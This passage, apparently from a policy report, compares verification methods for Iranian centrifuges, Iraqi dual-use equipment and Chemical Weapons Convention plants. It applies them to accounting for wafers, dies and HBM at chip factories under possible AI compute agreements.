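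Efficiency percentages caused further confusion. In 2010, Oelrich told the *Financial Times* that Iran's centrifuges were working at 20% efficiency. *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, 2010) put the figure at 45 to 66%. The paper used a newer output figure of 0.9 SWU, but its range came entirely from uncertainty about whether Iran's target was 1.36 or 2 SWU.

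### A fixed value and an agreed test

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected Iran to replace its IR-1s with more powerful machines after ten years, so they needed a way to decide how many new machines equaled one old one. The deal's nuclear rules, in EEAS's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, required the parties to agree on a measurement method before the deal took effect. They finished it two days before then. Iran's foreign ministry published the decision that December, according to the state news agency IRNA (2016).

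EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) sets the IR-1's output at 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience". *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) estimates a slightly lower output of 0.8 from the IAEA's records. But with a fixed value, the parties didn't have to argue about logbooks or idle machines.

For the IR-2m and the IR-4, the parties agreed on a test:

1. The IAEA picks a cascade at random. Iran declares its rotor speed, gas flows, temperature and layout, which must be the layout it uses for production.
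2. Iran feeds natural uranium into the cascade at a constant rate for nine hours, which gives the flow time to settle.
3. For the next three hours, Iran collects all the product and waste in empty containers of known weight.
4. Iran and the IAEA weigh the contents. Iran mixes the samples and analyses half of them, and the IAEA analyses the other half in its own laboratory.
5. Iran repeats the run with the feed 15% above and 15% below the declared rate, and then carries out the whole set again on the same cascade. The result is the average of the two runs at the declared rate.

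This would have settled most of the technical arguments of 2009. Inspectors would check that every centrifuge in the cascade was running, so nobody could dispute the number of centrifuges to divide by. They would weigh the gas instead of relying on logbooks, and measure the enrichment of the waste instead of inferring it. But a cascade of 174 IR-2ms would make only 50 to 60 grams of low-enriched uranium in three hours, so a modest error in weighing could change the number of machines Iran was allowed.

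Iran chose the settings for the test, so the result would not have shown a centrifuge's maximum capacity. Iran had an incentive to choose poor settings, since a low result would allow it more machines. Varying the feed by 15% would presumably have helped inspectors see whether the declared rate was far below the maximum.

### Exchanging old machines for new ones

A confidential plan, obtained by the Associated Press in July 2016, tied the number of centrifuges Iran could have to the output of each machine. The Institute for Science and International Security published the plan's text soon afterwards. By the end of the deal's thirteenth year, Iran could have 3,500 IR-4 centrifuges if each did 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each did 5 or more. Between those values, the number would fall in proportion as output rose. Similar rules applied to the IR-2m, and any IR-1s still running would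 reduce the allowance.

| Measured output per machine | Machines allowed | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 SWU | 3,500 | 11,550 SWU |
| 3.6 SWU | 3,500 | 12,600 SWU |
| 4.2 SWU | About 3,000 | About 12,600 SWU |
| 5 SWU | 2,500 | 12,500 SWU |
| 6 SWU | 2,500 | 15,000 SWU |

In the middle of the table, the rule limits capacity and lets the number of machines vary. Above 5 SWU per machine, it limits the number of machines instead, and Iran would keep the capacity gained from any further improvement. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that this rewarded Iran for making its rotors spin faster. An understated test result would have had a similar effect. If a machine capable of 5 SWU had tested at only 3.6, Iran could have installed 3,500 of them, which would actually have provided 17,500 SWU. The plan called for new measurements every eight months, which would have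 limited how long Iran could benefit.

Iran would have cut its machines from 5,060 to about 3,000 while more than doubling its enrichment capacity. Counting one cascade each of the IR-6 and the still more powerful IR-8, the Institute expected about 14,600 SWU a year by the end of year 13 and a breakout time of four months. In response to the Associated Press story, carried by CBS News, the State Department said that breakout time would shrink only gradually, largely because the limit on Iran's uranium stock would last until year 15. The stock limit mattered a great deal, because at 14,600 SWU a year, producing a bomb's worth of material would take just under four months with 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas but only about five weeks with 1,240 kilograms.

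The tests almost certainly never took place, because Iran had abandoned the agreement long before any of them were due. The first one that counted was due at the start of year 11, which the Associated Press and the Institute both placed in early 2027, though counting from January 2016 would put it in January 2026. An earlier trial on a small IR-4 cascade was due within the six months before year ten, but Iran would have kept the results to itself. Estimates for Iran's newer centrifuges still rely on the kind of inference that caused the argument in 2009.

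### Fewer machines with more capacity

The test did not cover the IR-6, which became one of Iran's most important machines. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that an IR-6 does about 5.25 SWU a year in a full cascade, down from its 2016 prediction of 6.5. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), Goldston used IAEA data published in May 2025 to calculate that a cascade of 175 does 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 per machine, almost the same as the Institute's estimate.

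The table compares the Institute's 2021 estimates with Iran's claims, as Voûte and Lincy report them. The last column shows how many machines would match the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s at the agreed 1.0 SWU.

| Model | Iran's claim, SWU per year | Estimate in a full cascade | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2–3 | 0.5–1.0 | 5,060 |
| IR-4 | 6 | 3.3 | 1,530 |
| IR-2m | 4–6 | 3.67 | 1,380 |
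| IR-6 | 10 | 5.25 | 960 |

Different units may explain some of the gap between the claims and the estimates. The Washington Institute notes that people state SWU either per kilogram of uranium or per kilogram of uranium hexafluoride gas. For the same machine, the figure based on the gas is about 1.5 times as large. Iranian officials have claimed up to 24 SWU for the IR-8. If they meant kilograms of gas, that would be 16.2 SWU in kilograms of uranium, the same theoretical value that the Institute for Science and International Security attributes to a knowledgeable official. The confidential plan avoided this confusion by defining SWU in kilograms of uranium.

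As Iran installed newer models, the number of machines became a much worse guide to capacity. In November 2021, it had about 2,100 advanced centrifuges and 6,290 IR-1s, but the advanced ones together had 48% more capacity than the IR-1s. The eight IR-6 cascades that Iran announced for Fordow in June 2024 would have doubled the number of centrifuges there. *Iran's Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant* (Albright, 2024) calculated that they would raise the plant's capacity by a factor of about 3.6.

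By early 2025, Iran was enriching uranium with almost 16,900 centrifuges, which had a combined capacity of 43,800 separative work units (SWU) a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Since November 2013, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium had grown by about 70% and their capacity had more than quadrupled. Centrifuges that were installed but not enriching could have added another 15,000 SWU a year, about three times the capacity of all the centrifuges that the 2015 deal had let Iran use for enrichment.

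Capacity in turn became less important as Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. It had 440.9 kilograms just before the attacks of June 2025. Goldston calculated that Iran had already put about 55,000 SWU into this stock, and that enriching all of it to 90% would take only another 564. That would be enough uranium for nine bombs by the IAEA's planning figure, at about 63 SWU each. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gave a higher figure, equivalent to 96 SWU per bomb, but still estimated that the centrifuges then operating could make enough for five to eight bombs within two weeks.

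A secret plant could therefore be much smaller than the Fordow of 2009, with its planned 3,000 IR-1s. In 2021, the Institute estimated that about 650 IR-6s could make enough material for one bomb in a month from Iran's stocks of uranium at 20% and 60%. Goldston calculated that with the larger stock of 2025, a single cascade of 175 IR-6s could do it every 25 days. The same number of IR-1s would take more than five months. Goldston thinks Iran could credibly be hiding one or more such IR-6 cascades, given the gap in monitoring since 2021. Inspectors have also lost track of the uranium stock, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described in June as unaccounted for.

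## Monitoring equipment that has permitted uses

Anyone running a hidden cascade needs a source of centrifuges. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran therefore extended monitoring to the workshop machines that make centrifuge parts. These machines are dual-use equipment, meaning they can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Iran, for example, also used such machines in its missile programme, which the deal did not limit.

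UN inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq in the 1990s, when they had to monitor much of the country's industry, as did the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who had to deal with chemical plants worldwide.

### Machines that make centrifuge rotors

A centrifuge's rotor consists of one or more thin-walled tubes, and in many models flexible joints called bellows connect the tubes. A flow-forming machine presses metal against a spinning form, called a mandrel, until the metal forms a long, thin tube. A filament-winding machine makes a carbon-fibre tube by wrapping the fibre around a mandrel.

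Under the deal's nuclear annex, published by EEAS, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those already inside centrifuges, and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number each one. Iran also had to declare the machines and mandrels it used to make these parts, along with their locations, and allow continuous monitoring. These rules were to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on centrifuges at Natanz.

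The annex limited what Iran could use its workshop machines for, but not how many it could own or how fast it could run them. Iran could make centrifuges and their parts only to meet the needs that the annex allowed. At the end of year eight, it could begin making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until after year ten.

Watching the machines and counting the parts were meant to support each other. If inspectors saw on camera that a machine had made 500 tubes but found only 450 new ones, they would know 50 were missing. To equip a secret plant, Iran would have had to take rotors from the inventory or make them on an undeclared machine.

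The second route was easier to hide. Iran did not have to declare flow-forming and filament-winding machines that it used for other work, and could have secretly diverted them to centrifuge production, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the nuclear deal. The same was true of materials such as carbon fibre and high-strength aluminium. Iran had to declare a machine only once it had used it to make rotors, and a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to report that.

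Monitoring also did not prevent Iran from misusing its declared machines. The IAEA reported in September 2022 that Iran had used them for purposes outside the deal, including installing extra cascades. Inspectors could report such a breach to other governments, but they had no power to stop the machines.

### How the IAEA lost track of the workshops

In February 2021, Iran stopped declaring its rotors and bellows and stopped letting inspectors see the recordings from the workshops. The cameras kept running, and Iran stored the data under IAEA seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency was to use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened, which required a complete record.

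The record was interrupted within four months. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some monitoring equipment and destroyed data, according to the IAEA. Iran then removed all four cameras, and the footage from the destroyed one was missing, Israel Hayom (2022) reported. Iran let the agency install replacements in December, but inspectors could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

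In January 2022, Iran said it would make rotor parts in Isfahan instead of Karaj. IAEA inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj and then removed the cameras. On 4 April, Iran told the agency that it had moved the machines to Natanz. The IAEA checked the same day, found every seal in place and concluded that the machines were not operating.

Eight days later, inspectors installed cameras at a new workshop in Natanz and removed the seals. Iran said the machines would start on 13 April, and the next day its envoy said that the agency could not see the footage until Iran returned to full compliance with the deal, according to Crisis Group. Inspectors knew throughout where the machines were, but in ten days they went from knowing that the machines were making nothing to having no idea how much they were making.

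That June, Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three or four weeks. By early September it had lasted more than 12 weeks. At Iran's request, inspectors had also removed the seals from a flow-forming machine that Iran had once used to make centrifuge parts. The IAEA could no longer tell how many rotors Iran was making, or how many of them it was making from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored.

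In a joint statement in June 2024, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (E3, 2024) said the IAEA did not know "how many centrifuges Iran has and where they are located". This is consistent with what the agency had reported about its lost records. Inspectors were still counting the centrifuges installed in the declared enrichment plants. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) used their reports to list the installed machines, but noted that the list was not an inventory of all the centrifuges in Iran.

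According to the IAEA's analysis of satellite images, the strikes of June 2025 destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. The images do not show how many production machines were inside. Iran had moved the production machines from Karaj to Natanz in 2022, so the strikes on Karaj may well have missed them.

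### Dual-use industry in Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Iraq could keep its civilian industry and its shorter-range missiles, but some of the equipment they required could also make banned weapons. In resolution 715 of October 1991, the Council approved plans to monitor this equipment over the long term. The IAEA was responsible for nuclear equipment, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest.

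Tucker (1996) describes an initial "discovery" phase, in which the inspectors compiled an inventory of Iraq's dual-use facilities and investigated its weapons programmes and suppliers. UNSCOM judged Iraq's early declarations inadequate and asked for new ones, which arrived only in January 1994, according to the UN (1994).

The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) sets out the system for monitoring dual-use equipment in Iraq. Inspectors made a baseline visit to each site to identify the equipment, tag it and install any sensors they needed, and they wrote a monitoring plan for the site. They then had to account for every item on the inventory until Iraq used it up, disposed of it or could no longer operate it. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months.

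For missiles alone, UNSCOM carried out 32 baseline inspections, tagged 182 items of equipment, and installed 41 cameras at 15 sites. A resident team began inspections in August 1994. The tags helped inspectors identify machines they had already recorded, but could not show what a machine had made since their last visit. For that, inspectors relied on cameras, repeat visits and other information. UNSCOM thought that no single part of the system would be enough.

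Inspectors also had to decide which equipment to monitor, and this depended on what Iraq already knew how to do. UNSCOM wanted to concentrate on production methods Iraq had mastered when monitoring inside the country, and on items Iraq could not yet make when monitoring imports. A mistake about Iraq's abilities could therefore leave important equipment unmonitored. For example, Iraq denied experimenting with a rocket fuel called UDMH, but UNSCOM had evidence that it had done so. If Iraq had learned to design engines for this fuel, UNSCOM would have had to change its monitoring of missile plants.

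Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then, the UN had replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors visited 411 sites in about four months. At sites UNSCOM had inspected before 1998, they established a new baseline, which involved identifying the contents of every building and checking the old tags, according to an account published by the Acronym Institute.

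The number of items was large. UNMOVIC (2005) knew of about 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment and material at 109 sites, an average of more than 70 per site:

| Field | Items |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 4,780 |
| Missile | 3,000 |
| Biological | 130 |

The missile figure is far higher than the 182 items UNSCOM had tagged a decade earlier, perhaps partly because it includes materials as well as machines. The small number of biological items would be a poor measure of the danger, because a few fermenters can be enough to produce a biological weapon.

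### Did the monitoring in Iraq work?

Looking back, UNMOVIC (2006) said that monitoring imports and exports had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods to banned programmes. UNMOVIC was judging its own work, but its view is consistent with the findings of the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Monitoring does not fully explain the absence of stockpiles, since sanctions had also restricted Iraq's imports and inspectors had destroyed much of its weapons equipment.

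Iraq's biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence against the monitoring system. In April 1995, UNSCOM reported "full cooperation from Iraq" in setting up and running the monitoring. Iraq was still concealing the full extent of the programme, which UNSCOM uncovered later that year. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the main production site, Al Hakam, and of about 60 pieces of equipment from three other facilities.

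One reason monitoring in Iraq could miss a secret programme was that UNSCOM had not designed it to search for hidden weapons, according to the UN's *Report of the first panel established pursuant to the note* (1999), which reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. UNSCOM had expected Iraq to disclose all its banned programmes first, and it left the search to separate investigations. This allowed the monitoring teams to be less intrusive, but also meant that a clean report from them covered only the equipment they knew about.

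The panel noted that simple, mostly dual-use equipment could make biological agents, and that Iraq could still produce them quickly and in large quantities. It did not expect any system to remove all uncertainty, and left politicians to decide how much was acceptable. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that the panel recommended monitoring that was "if anything, more intrusive". Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly disinterested, but the biological programme does support its recommendation.

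Even a good inventory went out of date quickly once inspectors left, as they did again just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Looters then stripped some of the monitored sites, and equipment from them turned up outside Iraq (UNMOVIC, 2005). UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said that the commission had a "snapshot" of Iraq from March 2003, and that the destruction of sites was eroding the value of its data (RFE/RL, 2004). UNMOVIC's inspectors never went back, and the Security Council ended its mandate in June 2007 (Security Council Report, *Update Report No. 10*, 2008).

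### Capacity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows countries to keep their chemical industries. It lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

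Article II, paragraph 10 defines production capacity as a plant's annual potential for making "a specific chemical" by the process it uses or plans to use. This is normally the nameplate capacity, which is the output shown in test runs under conditions that maximize quantity. If no nameplate figure exists, the plant's calculated design capacity is used instead.

Many chemical plants can make several products with the same vessels and pipes. Under the definition in paragraph 10, a plant that could make a dangerous chemical but neither does so nor plans to seems to have no production capacity for it. Capacity in the Convention therefore covers only the process a plant uses or plans to use, and leaves out what engineers could do by changing that process.

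The Convention required states to stop production at their weapons plants when they joined, then destroy the plants or, with permission, convert them to peaceful uses. The schedule for destruction measured progress by the production capacity that remained. Output could not have shown progress, because it was supposed to be zero from the start.

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals also limit equipment. A state may make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. Apart from some smaller exceptions, it must do so at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously.

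A separate rule bars a state from acquiring more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year, or having more than one tonne at any time, for these permitted purposes. The limit on vessels would not by itself keep a state within these amounts. Suppose that each litre of vessel yields 100 grams of product per batch (an invented figure). A facility with 500 litres would make 50 kilograms per batch and reach one tonne after 20 batches, or ten weeks at two batches a week.

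The vessel limit makes a much larger violation difficult. On the same assumption, producing 100 tonnes in a year would take 2,000 batches, or more than five a day. Inspectors can also check a vessel's size in a single visit, whereas checking the one-tonne limit requires production records and measurements.

### Output thresholds for ordinary chemical plants

For the rest of the chemical industry, whether a plant must be declared depends on how much it has made or used. The table gives the annual thresholds in the Convention's Verification Annex.

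| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 precursors, used to make other chemicals | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
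| Other unlisted organic chemicals, in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical that a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. The Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production, in the previous year or the next. A plant able to make 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year would not have to make a declaration if it made 20 tonnes last year and expected to make 20 next year.

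Once a plant passes the threshold for Schedule 2, it does have to declare its production capacity for each declared chemical, along with the quantities involved. Inspectors can compare the two. If a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes reports making 50, they know it could have made far more and can look more closely at its records.

The Convention gives no reason for limiting equipment in one case and setting output thresholds in the other, but a likely reason is the difference in legitimate demand. There is little legitimate need for large quantities of a nerve agent, so restricting a state to small vessels does little harm to its economy. The same restriction on plastics or pesticides would shut down the industry. Even requiring declarations from every plant that could be modified to make a listed chemical would cover many factories that have never made one.

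The output thresholds reduce the number of plants to inspect but depend heavily on honest reporting. If a plant broke the rules by not declaring a listed chemical it made, routine inspectors might have no reason to visit. The Convention therefore lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years, so the value of challenge inspections as a deterrent is hard to judge.

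Chlorine shows the limits of both approaches. It is not on any of the schedules, because industry makes huge quantities of it for uses such as water treatment and plastics. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, since the Convention bans any toxic chemical unless it is for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government at the time denied responsibility. An accurate inventory of the country's chlorine plants would not have revealed a plan for such an attack.

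### Possession and use

A rule on how equipment is used is harder to check than a rule on possessing it, because the violation may be over before inspectors arrive. If a facility installs a 200-litre vessel where the limit is 100, it is in violation for as long as it has the vessel, so an inspector who misses it in March can still find it in June. But a flow-forming machine can make centrifuge rotors for three months and then go back to making missile parts. If inspectors have no record of those months, they can't detect the rotor production by confirming that the machine is where Iran declared it.

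A ban on possession also gives other governments more warning than a rule on use, because a state that breaks the ban has to buy, build or hide a machine, which takes time and may attract attention. A state can break a rule on use with equipment that it already owns legally. But a ban on possession is practical only if the state can do without the equipment or needs very little of it. Iraq, for example, could not have run an ordinary chemical industry without the thousands of items on UNMOVIC's inventory.

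Some monitoring methods leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A broken seal shows that someone may have run a machine, even if nobody was watching. But seals work only for machines that are supposed to stay off. For machines that had to keep running, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on numbering every rotor tube and bellows, so that inspectors could count the parts as well as watch the machines, provided that Iran let them see both.

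## Measuring what machines do

No agreement limits the number of centrifuges at most commercial enrichment plants, and IAEA inspections there centre on the uranium. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for plant designers, inspectors try to detect three violations:

- removing declared uranium from the plant
- enriching uranium that the operator never declared
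- enriching uranium above the declared maximum, especially to levels usable in weapons

An operator could commit any of these without adding a centrifuge, so a count of machines would miss them all.

### How inspectors got into the cascade halls

Centrifuge designs are secret, partly because they are commercially valuable and partly because they could help another state build a weapons plant. Walker (2017) recounts in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that governments and inspectors disagreed for more than a decade about how much access inspectors could have to sensitive areas such as the cascade halls. The project began in November 1980. Its members were the inspectors of the IAEA and Euratom (the European nuclear agency) and six holders of centrifuge technology: Australia, Japan, the United States, and the three owners of the enrichment company URENCO (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands).

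Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times.

Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, point out that the 1983 approach did not address undeclared feed. An operator could bring in an unrecorded cylinder of natural uranium, enrich it, and take away both the product and the waste, and the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance.

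In 2006 the IAEA drew up a new model approach that covered all three violations. It added random inspections and a "mailbox", a file of declarations that the operator cannot later change. The operator reports each filled or disconnected cylinder, typically within a day, and keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can then compare the cylinders with the declarations.

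### The uranium balance

The main check is a sum, which inspectors work out once for all the uranium and again for uranium-235 alone:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The answer is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipes. Boyer and colleagues give 0.2% as the typical error the IAEA expects in an operator's balance, the lowest for any plant that handles uranium in loose form. But commercial plants process so much uranium that 0.2% can be a lot:

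| Plant capacity, SWU per year | Uranium-235 fed in per year | Typical error in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6,300 kg | 13 kg |
| 3 million | 38,000 kg | 76 kg |
| 9 million | 110,000 kg | 220 kg |

The middle plant has nearly 70 times the capacity that Iran was using in early 2025. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about the typical error at that plant. To avoid false alarms, the agency sets its alarm at three times that error, or about 230 kilograms. Removing that much would have only about a 50% chance of setting off the alarm.

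At some plants, inspectors also compare the declared uranium with the separative work the plant was designed to do. Machine capacity is useful here, as at chemical plants, because it shows how much more the plant could have made.

### From scales to swipe samples

Inspectors weigh randomly chosen cylinders, usually on the operator's own scales, which they first test with reference weights kept under seal. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* puts the achievable error of a load-cell scale at 0.07%, or about 8 kilograms on a load of 11 tonnes. Calibrated weighing means inspectors don't have to rely on operators' logbooks, which caused confusion in the 2009 dispute over Natanz.

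To measure enrichment, inspectors can hold a gamma-ray detector against a cylinder of uranium or send a sample to a laboratory. For low-enriched uranium, portable detectors have errors of about 3 to 7%, and laboratory methods 0.07 to 0.14%. If the operator declares an enrichment of 5%, a portable reading could easily be off by 0.3 percentage points, while a laboratory result would typically be within 0.01. The portable detector is accurate enough to identify a cylinder with the wrong contents, but detecting repeated removal of small amounts requires laboratory analysis, which can take months.

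The agency wants every cylinder to be available for checking and aims to verify at least 20% of the flow. At that minimum, a single falsified cylinder would have a one-in-five chance of being selected. If the operator falsified five, inspectors would have about a 67% chance of selecting at least one.

Online enrichment monitors measure the enrichment of uranium hexafluoride gas as it flows through a pipe. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes how they work. A detector on the outside of the pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, while pressure and temperature readings give the gas density, and so the total amount of uranium. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives the enrichment level. In tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the same calibration worked for gas at enrichment levels from 0.71%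 to 93.7%. Combined with continuous weighing of the cylinders, the monitor could also give a running balance of uranium-235.

The IAEA installed an on-line enrichment monitor at Natanz shortly before the 2015 deal took effect, which made it possible to measure enrichment around the clock, according to Iran Watch's *New IAEA Uranium Enrichment Monitor to Verify Iran’s Commitments under JCPOA*. One weakness of these monitors is that uranium deposits inside the pipe emit the same gamma rays as the gas, so analysts have to estimate the deposits' signal and subtract it, as Ely, Guerrero and colleagues (2021) explain in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability*.

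Better monitors could replace much of the laboratory work. Boyer and colleagues calculated that inspectors at a 3-million-SWU plant would need 116 laboratory samples a year under the 1983 approach, but only 20 if they had an advanced monitor and automatic readings from the operator's scales.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records when anyone opens or cuts the loop. If the seal on a cylinder is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the cylinder again.

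Inspectors in the cascade hall look for new pipes, valves and places to feed in or withdraw gas. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the uranium particles the cloths pick up. The IAEA has used this method, called swipe sampling, at enrichment plants since 1996. Because particles stay behind, the samples can reveal enrichment that ended before the inspectors arrived.

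In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges without declaring the change. Samples from the plant also contained particles enriched to 83.7%, above the declared level of 60%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Neither finding concerned the number of centrifuges.

### Counterparts in a chip factory

Proposals for AI agreements contain little detail about factory records, so the matches in the table are inferences from how chip factories work.

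| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | Ordinary business record? | What inspectors would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in against product and waste out | Wafers started against wafers finished, scrapped and still in process | Yes | Spot counts |
| Weighing and sampling of cylinders | Counts of good and faulty dies at test | Yes, sometimes at another company | Retests of random dies |
| Online enrichment monitor | Exposure counter that identifies the photomask in use | Yes, in the factory's own logs | A tamper-resistant counter and mask reader |
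| Declared layout of pipes and cascades | Photomask register | Partly: factories track masks, but not by treaty category | A register open to inspectors |
| Seals | Seals on idle scanners and stored photomasks | No | The seals |
| Short-notice access | Comparing the wafers and mask in a scanner with the day's declaration | No | A right of entry |
| Swipe samples | Examining random finished dies to identify the design | No | A laboratory |
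| Matching a shipper's records with the receiver's | Deliveries of dies to packaging plants, and receipts of HBM | Yes, at both ends | Access to both companies' records |

Chip factories already have most of this information because they could not run without it, but they also control it. Inspectors would need new instruments mainly on the scanners, to get a count that managers could not edit. A factory with 100 scanners would need 100 counters. By comparison, monitoring every header pipe at an enrichment plant with eight units could take up to 24 detectors, according to *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*.

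Wafers are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because each has its own identification number and inspectors can count them exactly instead of weighing them. But a much larger share of the material is in process at any time. At an enrichment plant, the uranium inside the machinery is a small part of the year's flow. A chip factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 30,000 unfinished wafers. Inspectors would have to count these too, because managers could otherwise claim that a missing wafer was still among them.

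Undeclared wafers are the counterpart of undeclared centrifuge feed. Blank wafers are cheap and widely available, so a factory could process some without recording them, and its wafer balance would still look perfect. An exposure counter would register the extra exposures, but it would also count those made when a factory strips off a badly printed film and prints the layer again. If 10,000 wafers need 80 exposures each, repeating 2% of the 800,000 exposures adds 16,000, as many as 200 undeclared wafers would need. Inspectors could tell the two apart only if the counter also read each wafer's identification number.

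Of the methods used to monitor centrifuges, swipe sampling has the weakest counterpart in chipmaking. Inspectors can examine finished dies to learn what a factory made, but only if they can obtain them, and accelerators that have already shipped leave behind no equivalent of uranium particles. Evidence of past production would have to come from logs, cameras and customers.

Scher and Thiergart propose similar accounting for data centres. Operators would keep a register of what their chips had done, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

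### Following 3,000 wafers

Suppose a factory declares 10,000 finished wafers in a month, 3,000 of them for accelerators. At about 65 dies per wafer, the accelerator wafers hold 195,000 dies. The factory reports a yield of 60%. (The 30% in the earlier example was pessimistic.) Each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and 90% of packages work. The table tracks these wafers at yields of 55%, 60% and 65%.

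| | 55% yield | 60% yield (reported) | 65% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator dies printed | 195,000 | 195,000 | 195,000 |
| Good dies | 107,250 | 117,000 | 126,750 |
| Packages started | 53,625 | 58,500 | 63,375 |
| HBM stacks used | 429,000 | 468,000 | 507,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 48,260 | 52,650 | 57,040 |

If the true yield were 65%, the factory could record 9,750 working dies a month as faulty and keep them. That would be enough for about 4,400 accelerators a month, or 53,000 a year, which is a full month of declared production. The hidden dies would be 8% of the reported total, about 40 times the 0.2% error that the IAEA expects in a uranium balance.

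Whether inspectors should accept a five-point difference as normal depends on its cause. Chance explains very little of it. If each die failed independently, the month's total would typically vary by only about 220 dies. Wafers in the same lot of up to 25 may share defects, which would increase the variation. But even if yields typically varied by ten points from lot to lot, the average over 120 lots would vary by less than one point, or about 1,800 dies.

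A five-point drop over a whole month therefore needs a common cause, such as a contaminated machine or a change in the process. Such causes do occur, but engineers investigate them, and inspectors could ask for the evidence. A factory that understated its yield by the same amount every month would be harder to catch, because there would be no drop to explain. The IAEA's target values separate random from systematic errors because random errors largely cancel out when inspectors add up many measurements over a year, while systematic ones accumulate.

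Inspectors could avoid relying on the reported yield by also accounting for the faulty dies. At a 60% yield, there should be 78,000 faulty dies. If the factory had removed 9,750 good dies, only 68,250 would be left to destroy. If the good dies were still in the pile, to be collected later, one in eight of the supposed rejects would work. A random sample of 23 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one working die. A single working die might, however, be an honest testing error.

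Memory deliveries provide a separate check. Packaging the hidden dies would take another 39,000 stacks of HBM a month, and the memory makers' sales records should show who bought them. This check would fail if the factory stored the dies for later or the packager used smuggled memory.

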